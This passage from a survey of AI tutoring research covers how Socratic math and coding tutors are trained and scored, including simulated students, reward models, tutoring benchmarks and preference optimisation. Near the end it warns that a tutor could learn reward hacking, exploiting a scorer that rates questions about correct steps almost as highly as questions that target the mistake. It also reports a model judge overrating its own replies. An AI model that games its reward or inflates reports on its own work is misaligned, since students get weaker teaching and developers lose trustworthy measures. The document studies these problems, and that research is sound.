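The first two strategies matter a great deal, and the third makes almost no difference to problem solving. Mixing the worked problems into the dialogues was even worse than leaving them out. The near-zero teaching score without separate instructions fits Google's experience with LearnLM, which also needed an instruction about when to withhold information. But the problems in the dialogues also came from GSM8K and MAWPS, so the results may not carry over to other mathematics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test on other datasets.

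### A lead of 12 points, on its own ground

The paper reports that SocraticLM's teaching quality surpasses GPT-4's by more than 12%. The figure comes from the first of its five evaluation dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Exchanges | SocraticLM | GPT-4 | SocraticLM without the 22,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Which of two replies is better teaching | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
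| Wrong answers | Whether the tutor notices a mistake | 100 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Right answers | Whether it accepts a correct answer | 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Explanations | Whether it answers a student's question satisfactorily | 100 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Irrelevant remarks | Whether it declines and returns to the problem | 100 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

For overall quality, ten people whom the paper describes only as "well-educated" compared each model's reply with GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. They considered whether the tutor understood the student, gave useful guidance, asked a question without giving the answer, and was easy to read. The score is

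½ × (1 + (wins − losses) / all comparisons),

so a model that wins as often as it loses gets 0.50. A score of 0.62 means that SocraticLM's wins exceeded its losses by 24% of all comparisons. That could be 62 wins and 38 losses in every hundred, or 44 wins, 20 losses and 36 ties. The annotators agreed well with one another on a sample of 100 pairs. On the wrong-answer test, a gap of seven exchanges in a hundred could easily be chance, while the gap on irrelevant remarks is too large for that.

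Every test conversation came from the SocraTeach pipeline. The team kept the test problems out of training, but SocraticLM had trained on dialogues with the same kinds of simulated students, guiding questions and lesson style. The annotators also judged one reply at a time. No student answered the tutor's question, so the evaluation could not show whether it would have helped.

SocraticLM beat GPT-4 after training on replies that GPT-4 had written with an outline, examples and a Dean to correct it, but GPT-4 competed without that pipeline. The training taught the small model to withhold answers, as in a sample where a student shares 35 cookies among 5 people and gets 8 each. GPT-4 replies that each person gets 7, while SocraticLM asks the student to divide 35 by 5 again. The paper doesn't compare SocraticLM with GPT-4 and a Dean working together, which would show how much of the lead comes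 from the Dean.

SocraticLM has done much worse in other researchers' tests. These include Petukhova and colleagues' check of its factual accuracy, the later benchmark GuideEval, and a test by a team promoting a rival method.

### Planning the lesson first

Peng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, argue that earlier Socratic models imitate the style of questioning without any plan for the lesson, so the conversation wanders and ends without a proper summary. KELE divides a lesson into five stages:

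1. The student asks a question.
2. The tutor probes the concepts involved.
3. The student reasons towards a pattern.
4. The student forms a rule.
5. The tutor sums up.

The lesson can't skip a stage or go back. Within the stages there are 34 strategies, each tied to something the student might do.

KELE uses two models to run the lesson. A *consultant* assesses the student's latest message, decides whether to move to the next stage, and picks the matching strategy. A *teacher* then writes the reply. If the student answers two questions correctly in a row, or stays in the same state for more than two turns, the consultant must consider moving to the next stage. KELE's consultant still runs when the tutor is in use, whereas SocraTeach used its Dean only to make training data.

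Seven graduate students chose elementary science questions that could support a long conversation. GPT-4o checked the selection and wrote the dialogues, which people then reviewed. The 6,803 dialogues contain more than 42,000 turns, each with the consultant's assessment and advice. SocratTeachLLM, a nine-billion-parameter teacher model trained on these dialogues, beat GPT-4o on all nine of the team's measures. It avoided giving answers directly in 94.7% of turns, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4o. Eight graduate students judged single replies, and GPT-4o itself scored whole dialogues.

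SocraticLM came last on every measure and avoided direct answers in only 30.3% of turns. The comparison was unfair, because SocraticLM was trained on English mathematics problems and the test used Chinese science lessons in KELE's own format. Still, the result suggests that SocraticLM's tendency to withhold answers, which was clear on its own test set, doesn't carry over well to other subjects. Withholding answers also doesn't guarantee useful questions. EduChat, another model with Socratic training, withheld answers in 90.7% of turns but scored only 2.93 out of 5 for guiding the student, well below GPT-4o's 4.35.

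*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) takes planning further in a tutor for Python debugging, adapted from ScaffoldLM, a mathematics tutor that plans its lessons. Before each lesson, GPT-5-mini writes a plan with three to eight objectives, each something the student should come to understand or repair. The student can reach them in any order, because a program may have several tangled bugs that people fix in different orders. The lesson ends only when the student has shown evidence of every objective and the program passes its tests, so a student who finds a working fix without understanding it has to keep going.

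The student's behaviour is also more constrained than in SocraTeach. Each student has a profile with one to five misconceptions about the program. Each programming case gets three dialogues, one each with a receptive, an uncertain and a persistent student. The software draws a state at random before every reply. The receptive student is correct 40% of the time and incorrect 20%, while the persistent student is correct 25% and incorrect 35%. In the remaining turns, the student asks a question, shows understanding, gets confused or goes off topic.

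Separate verifiers check the plan, each student message, each tutor reply and the finished dialogue. Anything that fails is retried up to three times. This process produced 1,213 accepted dialogues on 419 programming cases. Kopytskyi and colleagues removed inconsistent turns, which left 8,183 tutor turns for training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. SocraTeach has nearly thirty times as many dialogues. The team says the cost of generating and checking dialogues limited the size of its set.

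The tutor was tested on 53 new programs, each with all three types of student, and compared with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-5 models that wrote the tutor's training data. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 2.

| Measure | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that gave the solution away too early | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Dialogues with at least one such turn | 12.6% | 33.3% |
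| Average length in rounds | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Stepwise scaffolding | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| Question quality | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Technical correctness | 1.79 | 1.86 |
| Adapting to the student's last message | 1.79 | 1.84 |

All four differences in score are statistically significant. Scores for relevance and for progress through the lesson showed no clear difference. The small model asked better questions and leaked less, even though its longer conversations gave it more chances to leak. But it was wrong about the code more often, and a well-formed question about a bug that isn't there can waste a lot of a beginner's time. A third-year computer science student independently scored 40 of the turns and mostly agreed with the judge. All the students in the test were models.

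### What the tutor picks up from its examples

A model trained by imitation also learns the habits of the model that generated its training data. GPT-4's Teacher tends to open with praise, and so does SocraticLM. When a student in the middle of a problem about collecting cans asks how to study grammar, SocraticLM replies, "That's a great question!" before returning to the cans. It tells the student who answered 8 cookies, "That's a good start!" This doesn't make it clear that there is a mistake, which a tutor should do by Petukhova and colleagues' criteria.

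The guiding questions cause a similar problem. One math exercise in the Teacher's prompt says that Randy has 60 mango trees, and its first guiding question is "How many mango trees does Randy have?" The student only has to read the number back. A model trained on thousands of lessons like this may well learn that a tutor's job is to keep asking something, which could explain the generic follow-up questions that Petukhova and colleagues noticed.

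Liu and colleagues hid the guiding questions during training and used the 22,000 extra exchanges to balance the data. When they left out the examples of correct answers but kept the wrong ones, SocraticLM recognised only 58% of correct answers, down from 98%, because the training had biased it towards judging answers wrong. Peng and colleagues relied on the 34 strategies and on human reviewers. These remedies change which habits the model copies, but SFT still gives it no examples of bad replies to avoid.

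### Students who learn too easily

In MathDial's test, a quarter of the simulated students reached the right answer with a tutor that only asked "What is the next step?", so they could apparently correct themselves with almost no help. Teachers who worked with the simulated students rated most of their behaviour as plausible for a sixth grader, but Macina and colleagues warn that the student model may over-represent some kinds of confusion and miss others.

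Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones. They used chats between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a mathematics platform, and had models write the student's next message. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction to act like a student made the same mistake about 2% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model did so only 8% of the time. A student could often have made some other reasonable mistake at that point, so a low score doesn't prove that the simulated mistakes were implausible. GPT-4.1 did about as well as the fine-tuned models at matching whether the real student was right or wrong. But it matched the kind of thing the student was doing, such as answering a question or asking one, only half the time, while the fine-tuned models did so about two-thirds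 of the time.

Liu and colleagues also found that when SocraTeach's Student chose its own state, it tended to play a student who was good at everything, or one who was weak only in calculation or knowledge. They added the extra exchanges to correct this. When SocraticLM was trained on the 35,151 full dialogues without those exchanges, it identified only 27% of wrong answers, as the last column of the evaluation table shows.

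The remedy helps a tutor notice mistakes but does less to help it understand them. A program made two of the five wrong answers for each exchange by changing a number by up to 10 or swapping an operator, such as a plus for a minus. A tutor can tell that $37 for the shirt is wrong, but no misconception produced that answer. The $34 answer came from a belief about percentages, which a productive question would have to address. GPT-4 wrote the other three wrong answers, and some of those may have reflected a real misconception.

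SocraticRepair's random draws stop the model from choosing easy students, and its profiles give each student a misconception to hold on to. But the odds of a correct answer depend only on the type of student, so a receptive student is as likely to be correct after a useless question as after a very good one. The dialogues can therefore teach the tutor how to respond to a confused student, but not which questions clear up confusion. This would be a more serious flaw in reinforcement learning, where the student's progress can itself be the reward.

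### Errors that the filters let through

The Dean has no rule for checking whether the tutor has diagnosed the mistake correctly, and one example in its prompt gets this wrong. In the example, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the Teacher asks how many she sold in May. The student answers, "Is it 48 plus 48 divided by 2? So, 72?" The arithmetic is right, but 72 is the total for both months. The Teacher asks whether the 48 should be added or whether the student should just halve it first, which is exactly what the student is confused about.

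In the example, the Dean rejects that reply because it "does not point out that the [Student] made a calculation error". The Dean instead asks the student to work out 48 plus 48 divided by 2 again, which will give 72 again. The shirt student's arithmetic was also correct, so a Dean that followed this example could replace the question about tax with advice to check the calculation. The example was part of the Dean's standard prompt, so it may have made many replies worse.

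Later projects check more. Human reviewers checked KELE's dialogues. SocraticRepair uses a different model, GPT-5.6-luna, for most of its checking, and its tutor verifier checks technical correctness as well as teaching. SocraticRepair also runs the student's code, which shows whether a repair works without relying on a model's judgement. A mathematics tutor could check an answer of $33 in much the same way. Running code can't show whether a question addresses the student's misconception, so a model still has to judge that.

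Training on clean data also doesn't guarantee clean output. SocraticRepair learned to write lesson plans from 419 examples that the verifier had approved. But one of its plans for the 53 test programs was unusable, and 41 of the other 52 contained technical errors. So when Kopytskyi and colleagues compared SocraticRepair's teaching with GPT-4o's, they gave SocraticRepair plans that GPT-4o had written and GPT-5.6-luna had checked. They suggest starting future versions from a stronger model or leaving the planning to a separate model.

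## Reward models trained on judgements of tutor replies

SocraticLM and SocraticRepair learned by imitating good replies, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons of replies, such as a judgement that the tax question is better teaching than the recipe. Developers can use its scores to train a tutor or to grade a finished one.

### From a preference to a number

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. It reads the conversation and the reply as one text. Then, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, the new layer converts the model's internal representation of the end of that text into a single number. At first the number is arbitrary. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability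 that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%.

Suppose a half-trained scorer gives the tax question ("Which price does the shop charge the tax on?") 2.0 and the recipe 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the scorer predicts that a judge will prefer the tax question 82% of the time. Training then compares the prediction with what the judge chose, using the loss

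loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the judge chose the tax question, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the judge chose the recipe, the difference becomes −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the two scores is about four and a half times as large in the second case as in the first.

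The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of 2.0 means little by itself. The loss also never compares replies to different students, so a reply about the shirt and one about fractions may both score 2.0 without being equally good. The scorer is trained on which reply the judge chose, but not on why. The label is the same whether the judge liked the tax question because it addresses the mistake or just because it ends in a question mark.

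### MRBench and its eight labels

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, the source of many of the judgements used to train tutoring scorers. The dataset is built from 192 mathematics conversations, each of which stops just after the student has made a mistake or shown confusion. Of these, 132 come from MathDial and 60 from Bridge, a collection of real online lessons in which an expert teacher rewrote novice tutors' replies. Seven language models each wrote the next tutor reply for every conversation, bringing the total to 1,596 replies, including the human ones.

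Four trained annotators labelled the replies on eight dimensions, mostly with "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The table shows how often three of the tutors got the best label. The novice figures cover only the Bridge conversations.

| Dimension | Best label means that the reply... | Novices | Expert teachers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | recognises a mistake | 43% | 76% | 94% |
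| Mistake location | points to where it is | 17% | 63% | 84% |
| Revealing of the answer | does not state the final answer | 80% | 91% | 53% |
| Providing guidance | gives a correct, relevant hint or explanation | 12% | 67% | 76% |
| Actionability | makes clear what to do next | 2% | 76% | 46% |
| Coherence | fits what the student has said | 50% | 79% | 90% |
| Tutor tone | is encouraging | 90% | 92% | 38% |
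| Human-likeness | sounds natural | 35% | 88% | 90% |

GPT-4 found more mistakes than the expert teachers did, but it revealed the final answer almost half the time. The novices rarely revealed it, but many of their replies were as uninformative as "this is a good try".

The labels don't record whether the tutor or the student does the thinking. A correct explanation and a correct question both count as guidance, and only stating the final answer counts as revealing it. The recipe for the shirt would therefore probably get the best label on most dimensions.

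### MathTutorBench: expert or novice?

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, turned these labels into preference pairs. For each MRBench conversation, they counted each reply's desirable labels and marked the reply with more as better, which gave 4,521 pairs. Another 3,615 pairs came from MathDial. In these pairs, the better reply is a message a teacher wrote early in the conversation to focus or probe the student, and the worse one is text from the worked solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on both sets.

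They tested the scorer on 482 pairs from Bridge, each a novice's reply and an expert's rewrite of it. The scorer ranked the expert's rewrite higher in 84% of pairs. Language models prompted to act as judges stayed below 70%, even with detailed instructions. Two reward models trained on ordinary chat preferences did only slightly better than chance, which supports the view that training for general helpfulness is partly to blame for poor tutoring.

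The source of the pairs mattered more than their number. Training on MRBench alone gave 80% accuracy, and MathDial alone gave 77%. A much larger set of 22,753 pairs, which contrasted GSM8K's guiding questions with its solution steps, gave only 60%. The team also subtracted a margin inside σ to require a bigger score difference when one reply had many more desirable labels. This spread the scores out but didn't improve accuracy.

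The 84% is less impressive because so many of the novices' replies give the student nothing to do. A separate classifier that judged only actionability reached 78% on the test set, so a scorer could do well by detecting whether a reply gives the student something to do, without assessing whether it is the right thing.

An example in the paper raises the same doubt. In it, Margaret is making two sandwiches for each of 24 people, using mini croissants that cost $8 a dozen. The student correctly works out that she needs 48 sandwiches, but then assumes two croissants per sandwich and gets $64 instead of $32.

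| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Praises the "fantastic approach" and mentions no mistake | −5.09 |
| Says that four dozen at $8 will cost 8 × 4 (a human teacher) | −1.91 |
| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs | 4.59 |
| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2 | 7.47 |
| Asks how many croissants each sandwich needs | 7.66 |

The two lowest scores make sense because one reply confirms a wrong answer and the other does nearly all the work for the student. Of the three questions, only the third addresses the mistake. The first asks for a number the student has already found, and the second asks about a correct step, although the paper describes it as directing the student to the exact error. The scorer rates the second question just 0.19 below the third, which by the Bradley-Terry formula gives the third a 55% chance of being preferred. This is a single example, but it suggests that the scorer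 is much better at distinguishing questions from answers than at distinguishing productive questions from unproductive ones.

### Does solving well mean teaching well?

*MathTutorBench* also tests whether a model can solve problems and judge students' work. For teaching, it reports a *win rate*, the share of a model's replies that score higher than the human teacher's reply at the same point. The conversations in the last column average about six turns, twice as many as the others.

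| Model | Problems solved | Win rate | Win rate in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM (Qwen version) | 73% | 39% | 28% |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |

Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between solving problems and teaching. The best evidence for it comes from comparing Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics, with the version of SocraticLM built on it. Socratic training raised the win rate from 6% to 39% but cut the share of problems solved from 88% to 73%. The model's score for judging whether a student's solution was right also fell from 0.43 to 0.05, where 1 is perfect.

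Across all eight models, though, the correlation between problems solved and win rate is close to zero (about −0.06). The largest Llama model solves one and a half times as many problems as the smallest but has practically the same win rate. LearnLM solves the most problems and shares the top win rate. Being good at mathematics doesn't make a model a good tutor, but these figures don't show that a good tutor has to be worse at it.

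The teaching score also depends partly on the prompt. When the prompt listed good tutoring habits, such as asking guiding questions, GPT-4o mini's win rate rose from 50% to 82%.

### Giving the criteria different weights

Counting desirable labels makes a friendly tone worth as much as a useful hint, and it produces many ties. In March 2026, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, gave MRBench's dimensions different weights:

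- 1.0 each for mistake location, guidance and coherence
- 0.5 each for mistake identification and actionability
- 0.25 each for not revealing the answer and human-likeness
- 0.05 for tone

A reply gets the full weight for the best label and usually half for the middle one, up to a total of 4.55. The weights were a starting guess based on reading the conversations. The penalty for leakage is very small. A reply that states the correct final answer still gets half of the 0.25 points for leakage, so adding "$33" to an otherwise perfect reply lowers its score by at most 0.125 points unless it also changes another label.

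Four annotators then compared pairs of replies directly. They agreed with the ranking 88% of the time when the weighted scores were more than half a point apart, and less often when the scores were closer. In one disagreement, a student says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. A reply reminding the student to multiply before adding received the maximum score of 4.55, while "Great try! What was your first step?" received 3.30. The annotators preferred the second reply because it made the student explain. But it doesn't tell the student that 99 is wrong and, like the vague question about the shirt, it could follow almost any wrong answer.

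After discussing their choices, the annotators agreed on an order of importance. Factual accuracy comes first, followed by identifying the mistake, scaffolding with a clear next step, addressing the core misconception, not revealing the final answer, and clarity. They also agreed that a tutor should give the solution when scaffolding has failed.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Petukhova and Kochmar kept these direct comparisons for testing. For training, they used 2,979 pairs ranked by the weighted labels and had Claude Sonnet 4 make more by *minimal revision*, changing one aspect of a reply and leaving the rest alone. Claude worsened good replies in one of five ways, such as making them less targeted or revealing the answer, and improved flawed ones in one of four ways.

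For the shirt, it might turn "Which price does the shop charge the tax on?" into "Which number should you look at again?" The second question is about as long and as polite as the first but no longer targets the misconception. If the replies also differed in length and tone, the scorer could learn to rely on those differences instead. Other pairs compared a reply improved in every respect with one improved in only one, or a sound reply with a factually wrong one. The final synthetic set had 11,346 pairs. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings.

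The table shows how often each scorer matched the human choice on 414 test pairs.

| Scorer | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general purpose) | 8 billion | 64% |
| RewardAnything (given a written description of good tutoring) | 8 billion | 68% |
| MathTutorBench's scorer | 1.5 billion | 69% |
| New scorer, weighted labels only | 0.5 billion | 68% |
| New scorer, synthetic pairs only | 0.5 billion | 69% |
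| New scorer, weighted labels and all synthetic pairs | 0.5 billion | 69% |
| New scorer, weighted labels and pairs that improve mistake identification | 0.5 billion | 74% |

A model with half a billion parameters beat two models sixteen times larger. It also beat MathTutorBench's scorer, which was trained on MRBench and may have seen some of the test conversations. On Bridge, the two tutoring scorers both scored 83%, so the 69% probably reflects a harder test.

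The last row calls for some caution because the team tried 17 mixtures of training data for the smallest model and highlighted the best. Results on these test pairs ranged from 67% to 74%. Two mixtures reached 74%, and the significance tests don't appear to allow for picking the best of 17. With the same mixtures, the team's two larger models scored 68% to 70%. The difference between 69% and 74% is about 20 pairs. It seems safe to conclude that a very small scorer can match much larger ones at this task, but not that a particular kind of revision adds five points.

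Adding the 578 pairs in which the worse reply reveals the answer gave a score of 67%, slightly lower than without them. The annotators ranked revealing the answer fifth of six, so few of the test pairs may have depended on it.

### How far the judges agree

Researchers usually report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

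If two people choose between two replies at random, they will agree half the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. The projects here use slightly different versions of the measure, so small differences between their kappas mean little.

| Judges | Task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MRBench's four annotators, trial round | Label replies on eight dimensions | 0.65 |
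| MRBench's annotators in pairs, main round | The same | 0.71 |
| Petukhova and Kochmar's four annotators | Choose the better reply | 0.72 |
| The same four, close pairs only | Choose the better reply | 0.62 |
| Ten students and professors in Petukhova and colleagues' later study | Choose the better reply | 0.55 |

That is decent agreement for a subjective task, but the annotators in all three projects came from computer science or language technology. Maurya and colleagues didn't require teaching experience, because they thought it was enough for annotators to understand middle-school mathematics and judge replies as a potential user would. A student may well enjoy a reply that teaches very little, as some of the LearnLM experts found when they played students. None of these projects had teachers and computer scientists label the same replies, so it's unclear how much the choice of judge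 matters.

Training can also make annotators agree without making their judgements more accurate. The three annotators for *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether tutors treat different groups of students fairly, all research AI in education and refined their rubric over four workshops before the final labelling. This preparation should make their labels consistent, but the annotators could still share mistaken views about what helps students learn.

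Some disagreements are about teaching itself. In another of Petukhova and Kochmar's examples, a student has miscalculated how fast a driver must go to get home on time. In one reply, the tutor asks whether driving at 60 miles per hour for the whole trip would get the driver home on time. In the other, the tutor points out that only an hour is left and asks how that changes the required speed. Three annotators preferred the first because it leaves more for the student to discover, and one preferred the second because it is clearer. A Bradley-Terry model would match this three-to-one split by setting the scores about 1.1 apart. It would do the same if one reply were a bit better and one judge had been careless. The gap between the scores can't show that the first reply suits a confident student and the second a student who is close to giving up.

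Model judges agree with people less well, though the results vary with the task. Prometheus2's poor results, mentioned in the first section, come from MRBench. The small Llama 3.1 8B also did badly there, but Maurya and colleagues tried only one prompt. Petukhova and Kochmar got better results with stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 58% to 66% of the human choices, and 67% when combined. Giving them the guidelines in the annotators' order of importance worked no better than giving them a plain list.

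*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a stronger result. A model's ratings of replies had a correlation of 0.71 with those of eight people who had worked as mathematics tutors for an average of almost three years. The correlation was higher for how caring a reply was (0.79) than for how useful it was (0.54). The tests also differ in difficulty, because about three-quarters of the pairs that all of Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators judged had nearly equal weighted scores, and such pairs are harder to rank than a broad mix of good and bad replies.

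A model that judges its own replies may overrate them. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 and LoMTL, a small model trained to label tutor replies, to assess whether GPT-5's replies made the next step clear. GPT-5 judged that 76% of them did, and LoMTL 20%. The team read the replies and found that many revealed the full solution, which left the student nothing to do. In a separate comparison, LoMTL's rankings agreed with human preferences more closely than GPT-5's did, with a kappa of 0.52 against 0.44. But LoMTL can also overrate replies, since it judged that 92% of SocraticLM's made the next step clear, although they were often generic.

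### Outside mathematics

MathTutorBench trained its scorer only on mathematics conversations, as did Petukhova and Kochmar, and neither team tested its scorer on another subject. Maurya and colleagues say that their dimensions would need checking, and probably adapting, before anyone used them elsewhere. Petukhova and Kochmar think their method of making pairs would work in other fields. This is plausible, but using the method there would still require new judgements.

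A scorer trained on mathematics tutoring may well transfer poorly to other subjects. The English teacher in the first section ended by supplying the phrase "just under a quarter". MathTutorBench's scorer might well penalise that reply, because it was trained on thousands of pairs in which the text of a solution was the worse reply. A vocabulary exercise also has no chain of steps in which to locate a mistake. *TACT* (2026), a project on English tutoring, defined its own categories of teaching moves instead of reusing a mathematics scorer. *EduFair-Bench* has human labels for physics and chemistry as well as mathematics, so it should at least be possible to test transfer to those two subjects.

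### Used for grading, not yet for training

Google used LearnLM's reward model to train its tutor. The two mathematics scorers have so far been used only for grading. Petukhova and Kochmar left using theirs to train a tutor for future work, and their study with Nguyen, published three months later, instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on new synthetic pairs. Several other teams have trained tutors by reinforcement learning in which a prompted model judge provides some or all of the reward, as in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), *PEARL* (2026), *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) and *TACT*.

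Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor could learn to exploit weaknesses in their scorer, a failure called *reward hacking*. The croissant example shows how this might happen. If a question about a correct step scores nearly as high as one about the mistake, training on those scores would do little to teach a tutor to identify what the student got wrong.

The scorer also rates one reply at a time, and Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) found in *The Assistance Dilemma* that this can miss a lot. They used the scorer to grade replies in the middle of real tutoring conversations from Eedi. TutorRL-7B, the tutor from *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, averaged 8.68 and scored higher than the human teacher's reply 70% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was only slightly ahead, at 8.88 and 75%.

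The team then had both tutors teach a simulated student whole lessons on other problems. A Gemini model judged whether each tutor had given away the solution, and it counted leaving the student only a trivial step as giving it away. By that standard, TutorRL-7B gave away the solution in 83% of lessons and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%.

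## Preference training on tutor replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the tutor directly on preference pairs, so a developer doesn't have to build a reward model first. Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024), in *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, used DPO to teach Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to ask Socratic questions. They first fine-tuned the model on valid questions, then trained it on pairs containing a valid and an invalid question for the same point in a conversation.

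Pairs like these show what good tutoring looks like but not how it affects the student. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) added a second signal, the probability that the student's next answer will be correct. They did not have access to enough real students, so they used a model to predict this probability.

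### Four replies to the same student

The team used MathDial, in which human teachers tutored a language model playing the student. At each point where the teacher had spoken, it collected four candidate replies:

- the human teacher's own message
- a reply from GPT-4o, whose prompt listed the criteria for good tutoring and asked it to draw out a correct answer
- a reply from Llama 3.1 8B, whose prompt just told it to act as a mathematics tutor
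- a reply from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, with the same short prompt

GPT-4o's replies were generally good and the smallest model's were generally poor, which was useful because DPO needs both good and bad examples. The human messages often had a higher predicted chance of a correct student answer than GPT-4o's did. The team attributes this to the human messages being short.

### Predicting the next answer

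The predictions came from LLMKT, a model that tracks what a student knows during a conversation. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) built it in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*. They used GPT-4o to mark students' answers in tutoring conversations as correct or incorrect, and to list the skills from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, that each answer required. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to estimate from the conversation, including the tutor's latest message, how likely the student was to have mastered each skill. LLMKT's prediction is the average of those estimates.

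Suppose the tax question ("Which price does the shop charge the tax on?") requires two skills, and LLMKT estimates the student's mastery at 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. It averages the two and predicts a 0.6 chance of a correct answer. Averaging worked better than multiplying in the team's tests, although multiplying would give 0.27, which seems more sensible for a student missing one essential idea.

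On MathDial, LLMKT scored an AUC of 0.76. This means that, given one correct and one incorrect student answer, it assigns the correct one the higher probability of being correct 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is respectable, but building preference pairs requires LLMKT to predict which of four replies would help the *same* student most, which the AUC doesn't measure. A model could achieve a high AUC by identifying which students are struggling and which problems are hard.

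The skill labels are another weak point. They came from MathDial's existing annotations, which describe the task the human teacher set. A candidate reply that asked for something else was presumably still scored on the skills labelled for the teacher's task.

### What the rubric adds

Predicted correctness would be a bad reward by itself. The surest way to get a right answer from the student with the $34 shirt is to write, "The price is $33. So how much does the customer pay?" The tax question is less likely to get a right answer. If the student replies "the $40", the tutor has found the misconception, but the reward counts that turn as a failure.

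So GPT-4o also graded each candidate, with the human teacher's message in the prompt for comparison. It gave a yes or no on six items:

- Accuracy: the reply contains nothing false or misleading.
- Progress: it helps the student move forward.
- Error identification: it pinpoints the student's mistake.
- Strategic hinting: it offers new information or guidance.
- Withholding: it doesn't directly give the final answer.
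- Encouraging: it motivates the student to keep trying.

GPT-4o then gave an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score went into the training signal. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the overall score worked slightly better than the average of the six items, possibly because GPT-4o could give more weight to the items that mattered most at that point. Using the overall score also means that leaking the answer carries no fixed penalty.

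The combined score for a reply is

s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

where y is the predicted chance of a correct answer, r is the overall rubric score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The team normally used λ = 0.5. One reply counts as better than another only if its combined score is more than 0.1 higher, and closer replies don't form a pair. This gave 9,662 training pairs from 3,080 tutor turns, or about three of the six possible pairs per turn.

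With invented values for y and r, the shirt works out like this:

| Reply | Predicted correctness (y) | Rubric (r) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The price is $33. So how much does the customer pay?" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| Recipe | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Tax question | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Vague question | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At λ = 1, only predicted correctness counts, and training would favour both the leaked answer and the recipe over the tax question. At λ = 0.5, the rubric also counts and the tax question outscores it by 0.2, so the two form a pair with the tax question as the better reply.

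It does less to discourage the recipe, which gives away the missing step. The recipe passes the withholding item because it never states the final answer. Its combined score is too close to the tax question's for the two to form a pair, and it is the preferred reply when paired with the leaked answer or the vague question. With these numbers, GPT-4o would have to rate the recipe below 0.45 for training to favor the tax question over it.

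### How DPO uses a pair

The team began with distillation, which is SFT on another model's output. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's candidate replies, froze a copy of the result as the *reference model*, and continued training the original with DPO. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β ln[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] ).

- x is the prompt, which contains the instruction, the problem and the conversation so far.
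- π(A|x) is the probability that the model in training would write reply A, word for word, after that prompt.
- π_ref(A|x) is the same probability for the frozen reference model, so the ratio shows how much more or less likely A has become since DPO began.
- β controls how far the model can move from the reference.
- σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, as it did for reward models.

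This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, with β ln[π/π_ref] in place of the reward model's score. The scores come from the tutor's own probabilities, so training doesn't need a separate reward model.

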